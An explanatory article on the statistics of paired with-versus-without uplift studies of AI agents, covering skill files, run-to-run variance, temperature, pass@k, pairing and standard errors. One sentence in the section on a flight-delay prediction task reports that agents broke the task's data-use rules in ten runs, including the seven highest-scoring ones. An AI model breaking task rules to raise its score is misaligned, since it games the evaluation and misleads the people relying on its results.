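# Statistical power and run-to-run variance in paired with-versus-without AI uplift studies

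## What a with-versus-without study measures

A with-versus-without study, or paired uplift study, compares results on the same tasks with and without some form of help. For example, the study might test a coding agent, an AI model that works through a task in steps, editing files and running commands through a program called a harness. The help might be a skill file, a short document of instructions that the agent's user has written for a class of tasks. Suppose the agent attempts 100 tasks with the file in its workspace and the same 100 without it, and completes 45 with the file and 40 without. The file may account for all, some or none of that difference, and any part due to run-to-run variance could disappear in a second round of attempts.

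The contents of such a file can be mundane. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) describes one that gives agents a command-line tool's new name, "hf". Without the file, the agent reliably typed the old name, "huggingface-cli".

A task is one problem that the agent attempts under both conditions. Each condition is an arm of the study, and a run is one complete attempt at a task in one arm. An agent can complete a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a single run is weak evidence about that task. The quantity of interest is the expected outcome, which is the success rate over a very large number of runs. The per-task effect on task x is μ₁(x) − μ₀(x), where μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) are the expected outcomes with and without the help. If the agent would complete a task in 70% of runs with the file and 50% without it, the effect on that task is 20 percentage points. The uplift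 is the average of the per-task effects over all tasks, which equals the mean outcome with the help minus the mean outcome without it. The 5 points in the example are only an estimate of the uplift from 100 pairs of runs, in which the agent perhaps completed 16 tasks only with the file and 11 only without it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials with people, avoids "uplift" as a primary label because the word presupposes an improvement. Organisations also use the word differently. The research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute uses it for the help that AI might give to people who want to do harm. An uplift calculated as the difference between two means can be zero or negative.

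### Points and ratios

Going from 40 successes to 45 and going from 5 to 10 are both gains of 5 points, but the first is a 12.5% increase and the second is a doubling. The absolute and relative descriptions are both correct, but they leave very different impressions.

Real results show the same thing. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, ran 87 tasks with and without skills that people had selected for them, three times per arm, using 18 combinations of model and harness. On average the pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Two of the combinations, both in the OpenHands harness, gained about the same number of points from very different starting levels:

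| Model | Without skills | With skills | Difference | Ratio | Share of the remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 points | 1.93 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 points | 1.31 | 32.6% |

The weaker model improved far more as measured by the ratio. The last column shows what Li and colleagues call normalized gain, which is the uplift divided by the distance between the baseline and a perfect score, and the stronger model improved more on that measure. The difference in points is the safest default because it translates directly into extra tasks completed. Ratios are unreliable near zero, where an increase from 1 success in 100 to 3 triples the success rate with only two more tasks completed.

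Each of these numbers depends on the model as well as the skill. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026), which covers 58 skills in production use, found that scores can rise from one model to the next while the lift from the skills shrinks, because the better model needs them less.

### Agents and people

With agents, an experimenter can start a task afresh as often as the budget allows. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) starts both arms from copies of the same container, an isolated software environment, so the agent gets identical files each time. But many harnesses now also keep notes between sessions, and Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that repeated runs stop being independent if the agent can read what it learned in an earlier run. The default protocol in their *SkillBuffBench*, a benchmark design that has no results yet, therefore gives every run a new session, a new working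 directory and an empty memory.

A person who has solved a problem with an AI model's help cannot then attempt it as though for the first time. *Principles and Guidelines* defines a treatment effect as the difference between the same unit's states with and without the treatment, and notes that no one can observe both at once. Trials with people therefore have to compare different people, or the same people on different tasks, and rely on random assignment to even out the differences on average. Participants in the arm without AI may also quietly use it anyway, which a sealed container would prevent.

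### What has to be fixed in advance

The question "Does the skill help?" must be made more specific before a study can answer it. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a critical review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills, Zhang (2026) adapts an approach from clinical trials. An international guideline requires trial investigators to specify the population, the treatment, the outcome, the summary measure and the handling of events that interrupt treatment. For agents, this approach involves five decisions.

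The average uplift in a with-versus-without study depends on its mix of tasks. In experiments by Li and colleagues, skills added 28.8 points on natural-science tasks and 9.7 on mathematics and operations research, so different proportions of these tasks would have produced a different overall average.

A study must define the help in both arms. "Without" usually means that the file is absent. In *Agent Skills Matter* (2026), however, the skill stays installed, and the prompt forbids the agent to open it and warns that doing so will fail the experiment. The other arm has no such instruction, which could itself alter behaviour. What the file may contain matters just as much. Li and colleagues require a skill to serve a class of problems and reject files that leak a particular solution. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, think the skills allowed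 under these rules still give too much help. They cite a task about finding flood days at river gauges, in which three skills supply the interface to call, the address of the threshold data and the code for counting the days. Uplift from files like these measures something close to the value of a worked solution.

The measured lift depends on which score is used. Over the same 947 pairs of runs, *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* reports a lift of 0.21 on a composite score and 0.18 on the outcome alone. Researchers who choose between the two after seeing the data could pick the larger.

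A skill uses tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and an agent that follows it may take more steps. Zhang argues that this extra computation is part of the help if the question is whether to install the skill. If the question is how best to use a fixed amount of computation, both arms need the same cap, set beforehand. The two questions can have different answers. In one case that Zhang discusses, Hajimiri and colleagues gave a plain web agent 15 steps instead of the previous 10 and trimmed the pages it had to read, and the advantage of several add-on methods over the plain agent often vanished.

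Failed runs are the easiest item to overlook. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that runs exhausted their time or budget in 1.7% of cases without skills and 4.4% of cases with them. If those rates held in the opening example and the analyst dropped those runs, the success rates would become 40.7% and 47.1%, and the uplift would grow from 5 points to 6.4 with no change in the agent. Dong and colleagues sensibly rerun or flag runs interrupted by a network fault or a crashed server, and never count them as model failures. Running out of an allotted budget is different, because the help itself may be the cause. Li and colleagues count a timed-out run as a failure only when they have no completed run to replace it, which favours whichever arm times out more often.

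### Available or used

At the start of a session, the harness shows the agent only the name and a short description of each skill, and the agent decides from those whether to open the full file. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) note in *Skill Roulette*, a planned study of how often agents open skill files, that completing a task does not prove the agent opened the relevant skill. Having a skill available and using it are therefore different treatments with different uplifts.

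Liu and colleagues measured uplift on 84 tasks, both when the model could choose whether to open the skills and when the prompt told it to load them all. Claude Opus 4.6 passed about 35.4% of runs without skills, 51.2% when it had the choice, and 55.4% when told to load them. The same files therefore gave an uplift of roughly 16 points when loading was optional and 20 when it was required. When loading was optional, only 62% of runs opened any skill. Another model, Kimi K2.5, opened skills in 86% of runs when it had the choice and did no better when told to load them all.

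In extreme cases, a study of availability may reveal little about the effect of a skill's contents because the agent rarely opens the file. In *mimeo* (2026), which turns experts' public writings into skills, the agent opened the file in 5 of 16 runs, so the paper calls its finding "a result about the deployment rather than the contents". *SWE-Skills-Bench* avoids this ambiguity by loading the full text at the start of every assisted run. The first design suits a company deciding whether to install a library, because it measures the effect of availability. The second measures the effect of reading the file, which an author needs to know when deciding whether to rewrite it.

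A less demanding way to estimate the effect of using a skill is to keep only the tasks on which the agent chose to open it. *Skill Following* (Cho and Park, 2026) takes each task on which a model searched for a skill and received one, and compares the result with a run of the same task without skill access. This measure replaces a cruder comparison between tasks with and without retrieval, which confuses the effect of the skill with the difficulty of the task. On one sample of 80 coding tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 6.2 points higher on the tasks with retrieval than on the rest, but on the tasks with retrieval it scored 15.6 points lower with skill access than without.

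Pairing removes differences between tasks, but Zhang uses a fair coin to show that it doesn't remove selection based on whether the agent opened the skill's file. In the example, an agent attempts 100 identical tasks once with a skill that has no effect and once without it, and each run succeeds if its own coin lands heads. In the arm with the skill, the agent happens to open the file exactly when its coin lands heads. It therefore opens the file on about 50 tasks and succeeds on all of them, while the runs without the skill succeed on about 25 of those 50. The skill appears to add 50 percentage points on these tasks and subtract 50 points on the rest. Over all 100 tasks, the expected difference is zero, which is the skill's true effect.

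Zhang splits the apparent effect on the selected tasks into three parts, which in words are:

apparent effect = average per-task effect + luck of the selected runs with the skill − luck of their partners without it

Luck here is the amount by which outcomes exceed their expected values. The average gives more weight to tasks on which the agent opens the skill more often. With a separate coin flip for each arm, the sum is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. If both arms use the same flip, it is 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

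Real agents don't behave like coins, and the bias can run the other way. If an agent opens a skill file only after an early mistake, a useful file will look harmful. Cho and Park gave both arms the same random seed, which may cancel some of the luck, but nobody knows how much. They describe their measure as conditional on the protocol. Their negative numbers are a reason to look more closely at those runs. To show that reading the skill caused the harm, an experimenter would have to control whether the agent opens it.

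### Significance, intervals and power

This calculation assumes that the true uplift behind the 45 and the 40 is 5 points, that outcomes vary between runs of the same task with a variance of 0.12 in each arm, and that the per-task effect varies across tasks with a variance of 0.03. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a formula for comparisons of this kind, which gives a standard error of about 5.2 points for the measured uplift. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured uplift and the true one, and in this case it is about as large as the true uplift.

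The p-value is the probability of measuring a difference at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true uplift were zero. It is not the probability that the skill is useless. For a measured difference of 5 points, the p-value is about 0.34, so about one in three studies of a useless skill would produce a difference at least this large in either direction. A result is called significant if its p-value is below a chosen threshold, the significance level, which is usually 0.05. At that level, one in twenty studies of a useless skill would still produce a significant result. *Principles and Guidelines* calls for a level of 0.005 when a claim about AI's effects is new.

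A 95% confidence interval is the measured value plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here is about −5 to +15 points. If researchers repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true uplift.

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. In the example, power is about 16%, so five studies out of six would miss a true gain of 5 points. The sixth would report at least double the true gain, because only a measured gain above 10.2 points reaches significance. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. With 100 tasks and one run in each arm, it is about 14.6 points.

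Low power makes a null result hard to interpret. *SWE-Skills-Bench* tests each skill on ten requirements and labels it "Ineffective" unless p falls below 0.05. With so few requirements, a modestly useful skill could easily get that label.

### These tasks, or tasks like these

A last ambiguity is whether the result applies only to the tasks tested or also to others like them. A fixed-task claim is about how much the file raises the success rate on the 100 tasks the agent attempted. A task-population claim is about the wider set of tasks from which those 100 are taken to be a sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction for the scores of single models, between "benchmark accuracy" on the questions in the test and "generalized accuracy" on the broader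 universe of similar questions.

The second claim is more uncertain because another sample would have contained different tasks, and running the same tasks more times cannot remove that uncertainty. If the agent in the example ran every task 100 times in each arm, the standard error would fall to about 0.5 points for the fixed-task claim but only to 1.8 points for the task-population claim. This difference can change a study's conclusion. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of that publication, observes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

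Miller takes the wider view, treating the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen and infinite "super-population". That assumption about how tasks are selected often fails. For example, Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks that showed no measurable difference between the arms. Their 16.6-point result is usable as a fixed-task claim about the 87 tasks they kept, but it is probably too high as an estimate for ordinary work, because the screening removed tasks on which skills made little difference.

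## Why the same agent gives different results on the same task

The power calculation in the opening example assumed an average run variance of 0.12. If an agent completes a task with probability p, the run variance of that task is p(1 − p). This is zero when the agent always or never completes the task, and it peaks at 0.25 when the agent completes it half the time, so 0.12 is almost half the maximum. The variation has several sources, and an experimenter controls only some of them.

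### Sampling and rounding

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one token at random. The temperature setting controls how often unlikely tokens come up. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory an agent repeats itself exactly.

In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which a Qwen3 model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

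Results differ because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of operations. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away in the first step. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Other users' requests can therefore shift the computed probabilities slightly, which is enough to change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the same batch of requests always gives the same output, contrary to the popular explanation that results vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

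Number format and hardware also affect how reproducible a model's output is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that 32-bit arithmetic largely removes the numerical errors behind this variation. Spreading a model over more chips appeared to make its output less reproducible with the 16-bit formats.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change slowed a test job on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this kind of remedy, which makes the arithmetic repeatable, from a fixed random seed, which makes the sampling repeatable.

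Perfect repeatability would help with debugging, but experimenters would still need multiple runs. An agent that takes the same steps every time gives only one sample of its possible outcomes, so estimating its success rate requires runs with different seeds.

### Tools, time limits and hosted models

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists further sources of variation in the agent's surroundings: ambiguous tasks, slow or overloaded online services, retry rules and loose matching of answers. Researchers can separate some of these by holding part of the system fixed. For example, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) replaces real tools with simulated ones that always give the same reply, so any remaining variation comes from the model.

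*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) measures the variation that comes from scoring alone. A language model graded the same recorded runs three times, and the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. Complete reruns of the agents gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points, respectively. Three repetitions give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but noise from the grader could be as large as noise from the agent.

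When a task has a time limit, differences in speed can determine whether an agent succeeds. In Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, slow model responses, retries and software downloads use up the time for solving the problem. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that lifting the time and memory limits raised success rates by 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that agents solved reliably once they had enough resources. An agent working close to a limit may pass when the network is quiet and fail when it is busy. Terminal-Bench has since recalibrated its limits, and version 4.0 produces fewer timeouts than version 3.0.

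Crashes can be even more common. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) had to discard about 27% of its Terminal-Bench trials because the infrastructure failed before the agent produced a usable result.

The model can change without notice. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) fixed its agent versions and model names, but the providers could still change the software builds, load and routing behind those names. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a method that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version. Benchmarks also drift when outside software they depend on changes. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in a paper with the same main title as *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and repairing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points.

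Changes at the provider affect many runs at once, so extra runs on the same day do not average them out. If the two arms run on different days, such a change can look like an effect of the help.

### How an early difference grows

Every token an agent writes, and every reply from its tools, becomes part of the input for the next token. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured where pairs of runs on the same task first differed. For the coding model DeepSWE-preview in a simple harness, the median first difference was at the 5th token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. Both are within the first 1% of the run.

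In one of their cases, Qwen3-32B had to change the Paginator class in the web framework Django. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. The first run then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file whose location it had assumed, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

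A mistake can also spread through later steps that depend on it. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office workflows, most of them over 100 steps long, in real business software. In one workflow, Claude Opus 4.6 had to set up a company as a customer in an accounting program, but it created a customer record for the company's contact person instead. It then attached the invoices and a payment to the wrong record. The agent lost 10 of the 33 available points because of this mistake, although the customer record itself was worth only 1.

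Shi and colleagues use a calculation to show how fragile long tasks are. If a task has 12 checkpoints and the agent passes each with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, it passes all 12 with a probability of 0.95¹² ≈ 0.54. The run variance for the whole task is then about 0.25, the highest possible value. With 60 checkpoints, the probability of success falls below 5% and the variance to about 0.04. Adding checkpoints therefore makes the result less predictable at first, then more predictable as failure becomes almost certain. The best models in *SaaS-Bench* completed just 3.8% of the workflows, so their rate of full completion had little room to vary. Partial scores had more room, and for four models the best of three attempts averaged about 8 points higher than a single attempt.

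Runs can also differ in wording but reach the same result. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* cites a study of question-answering agents that took only 2.0 to 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs. Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that longer runs amplify variance. This is plausible, but the position of the first differing token cannot establish it, and the size of the variation has to be measured from the outcomes.

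### Ten runs of 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues made that measurement on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests that determine whether the agent succeeded. They used three models: the general-purpose Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding), and the larger coding model Devstral-2. They tested each model in two harnesses, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, at both its recommended temperature and temperature 0. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 task runs, 1.88 million tool calls and 25.58 billion tokens.

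The difference between the best and worst of the ten scores was 2.2 points in the steadiest configuration and 6.0 in the least steady. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for instance, solved from 21.4% to 26.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature. The standard deviation between scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Developers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points based on one run, but two runs of an unchanged agent could easily differ by that much.

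The table gives the mean score and standard deviation over ten runs, with the standard deviation in points.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
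| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any row, and the agents were clearly not deterministic. The standard deviation was higher in four rows, but this may be chance, since the true value could be about 30% below or 80% above an estimate from ten runs.

A standard deviation of 1.5 points sounds small because it describes an average over 500 tasks. If the outcomes of different tasks vary independently, the variance of the average is the run variance divided by 500. Working backwards gives

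σ² ≈ 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.11

per task, close to the 0.12 in the running example. The lowest and highest standard deviations in the study correspond to run variances of about 0.02 and 0.16. The independence assumption matters here. If a slow server caused many tasks to fail in the same run, the total would move more and this conversion would overstate the variance of a typical task.

### Steady totals, unsteady tasks

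A run variance of 0.11 would arise if the agent had a 50% chance of completing each of 225 of the 500 tasks and always or never completed each of the rest. A second run would change the result on about 112 tasks, but most of the changes from failure to success would be offset by changes from success to failure. The number of completed tasks would therefore have a standard deviation of only 7.5, or 1.5 percentage points.

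Measurements on other benchmarks show the same cancellation. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent built on GLM-5.1 through its benchmark five times, and the overall quality score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet of the 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that, on the same 50 tasks, the share whose results varied between runs ranged from 18% to 46% across models, while average scores changed by no more than 0.03. On a set of 87 tasks, a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 at least once in five attempts but only 12 in all five. If a study tests an agent only once per task, many of the tasks on which a skill appears to help will therefore reflect run-to-run variation instead.

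Two metrics make this instability visible. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task with success probability p, they are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ,

averaged over tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate them by considering every way of choosing k of the ten runs. If an agent completed a task in 5 of 10 runs, there are 45 ways to choose two runs. Both succeed in 10 of those pairs and both fail in another 10, so pass^2 is 22% and pass@2 is 78%.

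At its recommended temperature, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% on all five (pass^5). The 37.4-point gap is the share of tasks on which five attempts would give mixed results. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, a gap of 27.1 points. The gap widens as the number of attempts, k, increases, so comparisons between agents need the same k.

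The study's largest gain from repeated attempts came at temperature 0, where all five attempts should in theory have been identical. Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym rose from 35.4% with one attempt to 60.3% with five, an increase of 24.9 points.

### Run variance and intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues summarise consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between tasks:

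intraclass correlation = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + run variance)

An intraclass correlation near 1 means that an agent reliably completes some tasks and reliably fails others. The study covered 165 questions from GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use at three levels of difficulty, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires agents to find and combine facts from several documents. Both models could search the web, and the main experiments used 64 runs per question. A language model graded the answers, and any run longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong. The last column below is calculated from the published intraclass correlation and variance between questions.

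| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Intraclass correlation | Run variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 0.06 |
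| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent than GPT-4o on GAIA and less consistent on FRAMES. The GAIA conclusion needs care because, on the hardest questions, GPT-5 has twice the intraclass correlation of GPT-4o but also about twice the run variance. GPT-4o failed almost all of those questions almost every time, so its results varied little between questions or between runs. Its intraclass correlation was low because the questions barely differed in difficulty for that model. An experimenter planning an uplift study should therefore look up or measure the run variance itself.

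### Whether stronger models vary less

Run-to-run variance can fall or rise as models improve. It falls when a model goes from usually succeeding to always succeeding, as GPT-5 does compared with GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA questions, and rises when a model goes from always failing to sometimes succeeding, as on the hardest ones. Newer models may therefore vary less on an old benchmark but just as much on a new one designed to challenge them.

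*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) supports the first half of this pattern, finding that agent setups with higher average scores varied less from run to run. The agents had to find and operate specialist models for scientific tasks, such as estimating the distances of galaxies from images or predicting how RNA molecules fold. The researchers varied the information given to the agent, its use of reasoning, the instructions to check its work, the time limit and the size of the underlying model. They ran each of the 432 resulting combinations five times on each of four tasks, for 8,640 runs in all.

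Even so, about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts was between repeated runs of the same combination. In the RNA task, 72% of the combinations finished within the time limit on only some of their five runs.

*Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace in which each model ran ten times, attributes only 35.2% of the variation in scores to differences between repeated runs. This share depends on how much the models differ, so adding a very weak model lowers it without making any agent more consistent.

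Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied a single long task in much more depth. They gave an agent a working program that predicts flight delays and let it run up to 40 experiments to improve the predictions. The score was the probability that the final program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a punctual one. In the main part of the study, six pairings of agent and model each attempted the task 52 times. The standard deviation between runs of a typical pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' average scores. When the researchers compared three runs each from two pairings that used the same model, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws.

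Scoring noise was about 0.0005, so nearly all of this variation came from what the agents did. In ten of the 312 runs, the agent broke the task's rules on data use, and these runs included the seven highest-scoring ones. The figure of 0.0107 excludes these ten runs; including them would raise it to 0.0133.

Single runs were unreliable for comparing two models, even when one was stronger. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka replaced GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3, the average score rose by 0.0091. With one run of each model, the smaller one would still have scored higher 28% of the time.

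### Why lowering the temperature does not help

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove noise, unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature, because it can change what the test measures and make the remaining variance harder to reduce. The study of coding agents by Bjarnason and colleagues illustrates the first problem. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower in one harness and 15 points lower in the other, and its scores were no steadier.

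In Miller's numerical example of the second problem, a model answers true/false questions with a single token, and at temperature 1 its chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is 1/12 and the average run variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Repeating each question many times would eliminate the run variance and leave the variance between questions.

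At temperature 0, the model always gives the more probable answer, so it is always right on questions where its chance of being right was above one half and always wrong on the others. The run variance falls to zero, but the variance between questions, which repeated runs cannot reduce, triples to 1/4. The total variance of a single run stays the same.

In this example the average score stays at 1/2. In Miller's second example, the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Lowering the temperature raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4, because the chance was above one half on three quarters of the questions. The variance between questions increases about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

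The same rounding would distort an uplift study. At temperature 0, a skill file that raised the chance of a correct answer from 45% to 55% would have a per-task effect of 100 points, while one that raised it from 60% to 70% would have an effect of zero.

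## How pairing and repeated runs change the standard error

Unlike lowering the temperature, averaging several runs of each task reduces run-to-run noise without changing the agent's behaviour. The benefit depends on how much of the uncertainty comes from the runs rather than from the choice of tasks.

### Deriving the variance of the uplift

Suppose an agent attempts one task K times with the help. Each outcome is the expected outcome on that task plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ²_with. If the runs are independent, averaging the K outcomes leaves the expected value unchanged and reduces the noise variance to σ²_with/K. In the arm without the help, averaging reduces it to σ²_without/K.

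Subtracting one average from the other gives the measured difference on that task:

measured difference = per-task effect + average luck with the help − average luck without it

These parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add, even though the formula subtracts one of them. The per-task effect has a variance of ω² across tasks, which gives the measured difference a variance of ω² + σ²_with/K + σ²_without/K. The estimated uplift is the mean of n such differences, one per task, and averaging n independent quantities divides the variance by n:

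variance of the estimated uplift = (ω² + σ²_with/K + σ²_without/K) / n

The standard error is the square root of this. Miller derives the same split for the score of a single model.

The two σ² terms come from run-to-run variance, so extra runs shrink them as far as the budget allows. Extra runs don't change the ω² term, which comes from the choice of tasks. Extra tasks shrink all three terms. For a fixed-task claim, the ω² term drops out of the formula.

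The running example has ω² = 0.03 and σ² = 0.12 in each arm. An effect variance of 0.03 is a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, which is large next to an average uplift of 5 points. For instance, a skill file would produce this variance if it raised the success rate by 65 points on one task in 13 and did nothing on the others.

### What pairing removes

The formula has no term for task difficulty because a harder task is harder in both arms, and subtracting one arm from the other removes whatever they have in common.

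Without pairing, the agent would attempt 100 tasks with the help and a different 100 without it, and one arm might get the easier set by chance. The variance of the uplift would then include the full variation in expected outcomes between tasks in each arm. At success rates of 45% and 40%, a single pass-or-fail outcome has a total variance of 0.2475 with the help and 0.24 without it. Subtracting the run variance of 0.12 from each leaves 0.1275 and 0.12 for differences between tasks, which sum to 0.2475. Pairing replaces that sum with ω², which is 0.03.

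ω² equals the sum of the two between-task variances minus twice their covariance, so pairing helps to the extent that the same tasks are hard in both arms. For example, pairing halves the variance of the estimated uplift if the two between-task variances are equal, the correlation between the arms is 0.5, and there is no run variance. The correlation in the running example is about 0.88.

A correlation that high is plausible. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted a statistical model to agents' results on 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks. The difficulty that all agents share had a standard deviation of 2.41 on the statistical model's scale, which is not in percentage points. The part of a task's difficulty specific to one language model had a standard deviation of 0.88, and the part specific to one harness had a standard deviation of 1.03. The variance of the shared difficulty was therefore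 more than five times that of either specific part.

The table shows the standard error for 100 tasks per arm, in percentage points.

| Runs per task and arm | Different tasks in each arm | Same tasks, task-population claim | Same tasks, fixed-task claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 1.7 | 0 |

Pairing and repeated runs lower the standard error far more together than either does alone. Pairing alone lowers it from 7.0 points to 5.2, and 20 runs per task without pairing lower it to 5.1. Doing both lowers it to 2.0, because each removes a large source of noise that the other leaves in place. The true uplift of 5 points is then about 2.4 standard errors from zero, compared with about one for a single run per task.

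Increasing the runs from one to five reduces the standard error by 2.4 points, but going from five to 20 reduces it by only another 0.7. At 20 runs, ω² already accounts for 71% of the remaining variance.

Advice about repeating runs to measure a single model's score does not apply to paired comparisons. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times for each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so the scores depended mostly on which problems were in the test. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%, and by 23% for the model that varied most. In the running example, unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for the uplift by two thirds. Run variance matters much more there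 because pairing has already removed the variation in difficulty shared by both conditions.

### Measurements over 100,000 model pairs

Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, has the largest set of measurements on whether run variance usually dominates paired comparisons. Wang compared every pair of models on many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs in all. For each pair, Wang estimated the total variance of the per-question difference and, where the data included several answers per question, split it into run variance ("prediction noise") and effect variance ("data noise").

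In most of these comparisons, run variance was larger than effect variance. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the runs, so the effect variance was typically less than a quarter of the combined run variance.

Wang also found that the total variance is predictable. With one run per model and question, the variance of the difference between two models of similar accuracy p is roughly

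p(1 − p)

which is the variance of one model's score alone. For 100 tasks and a success rate of 42.5%, this gives a standard error of 4.9 points, close to the 5.2 in the running example.

Wang explains the rule with a simple theory in which the success probabilities of individual questions follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p. This distribution is U-shaped, with many probabilities near 0, many near 1 and fewer between. The average run variance of one model is then p(1 − p)/2. If both models have the same probability on each question, the effect variance is zero and the two run variances add up to p(1 − p). For an agent that completes 40% of tasks, the theory gives a run variance of 0.12, the figure in the running example.

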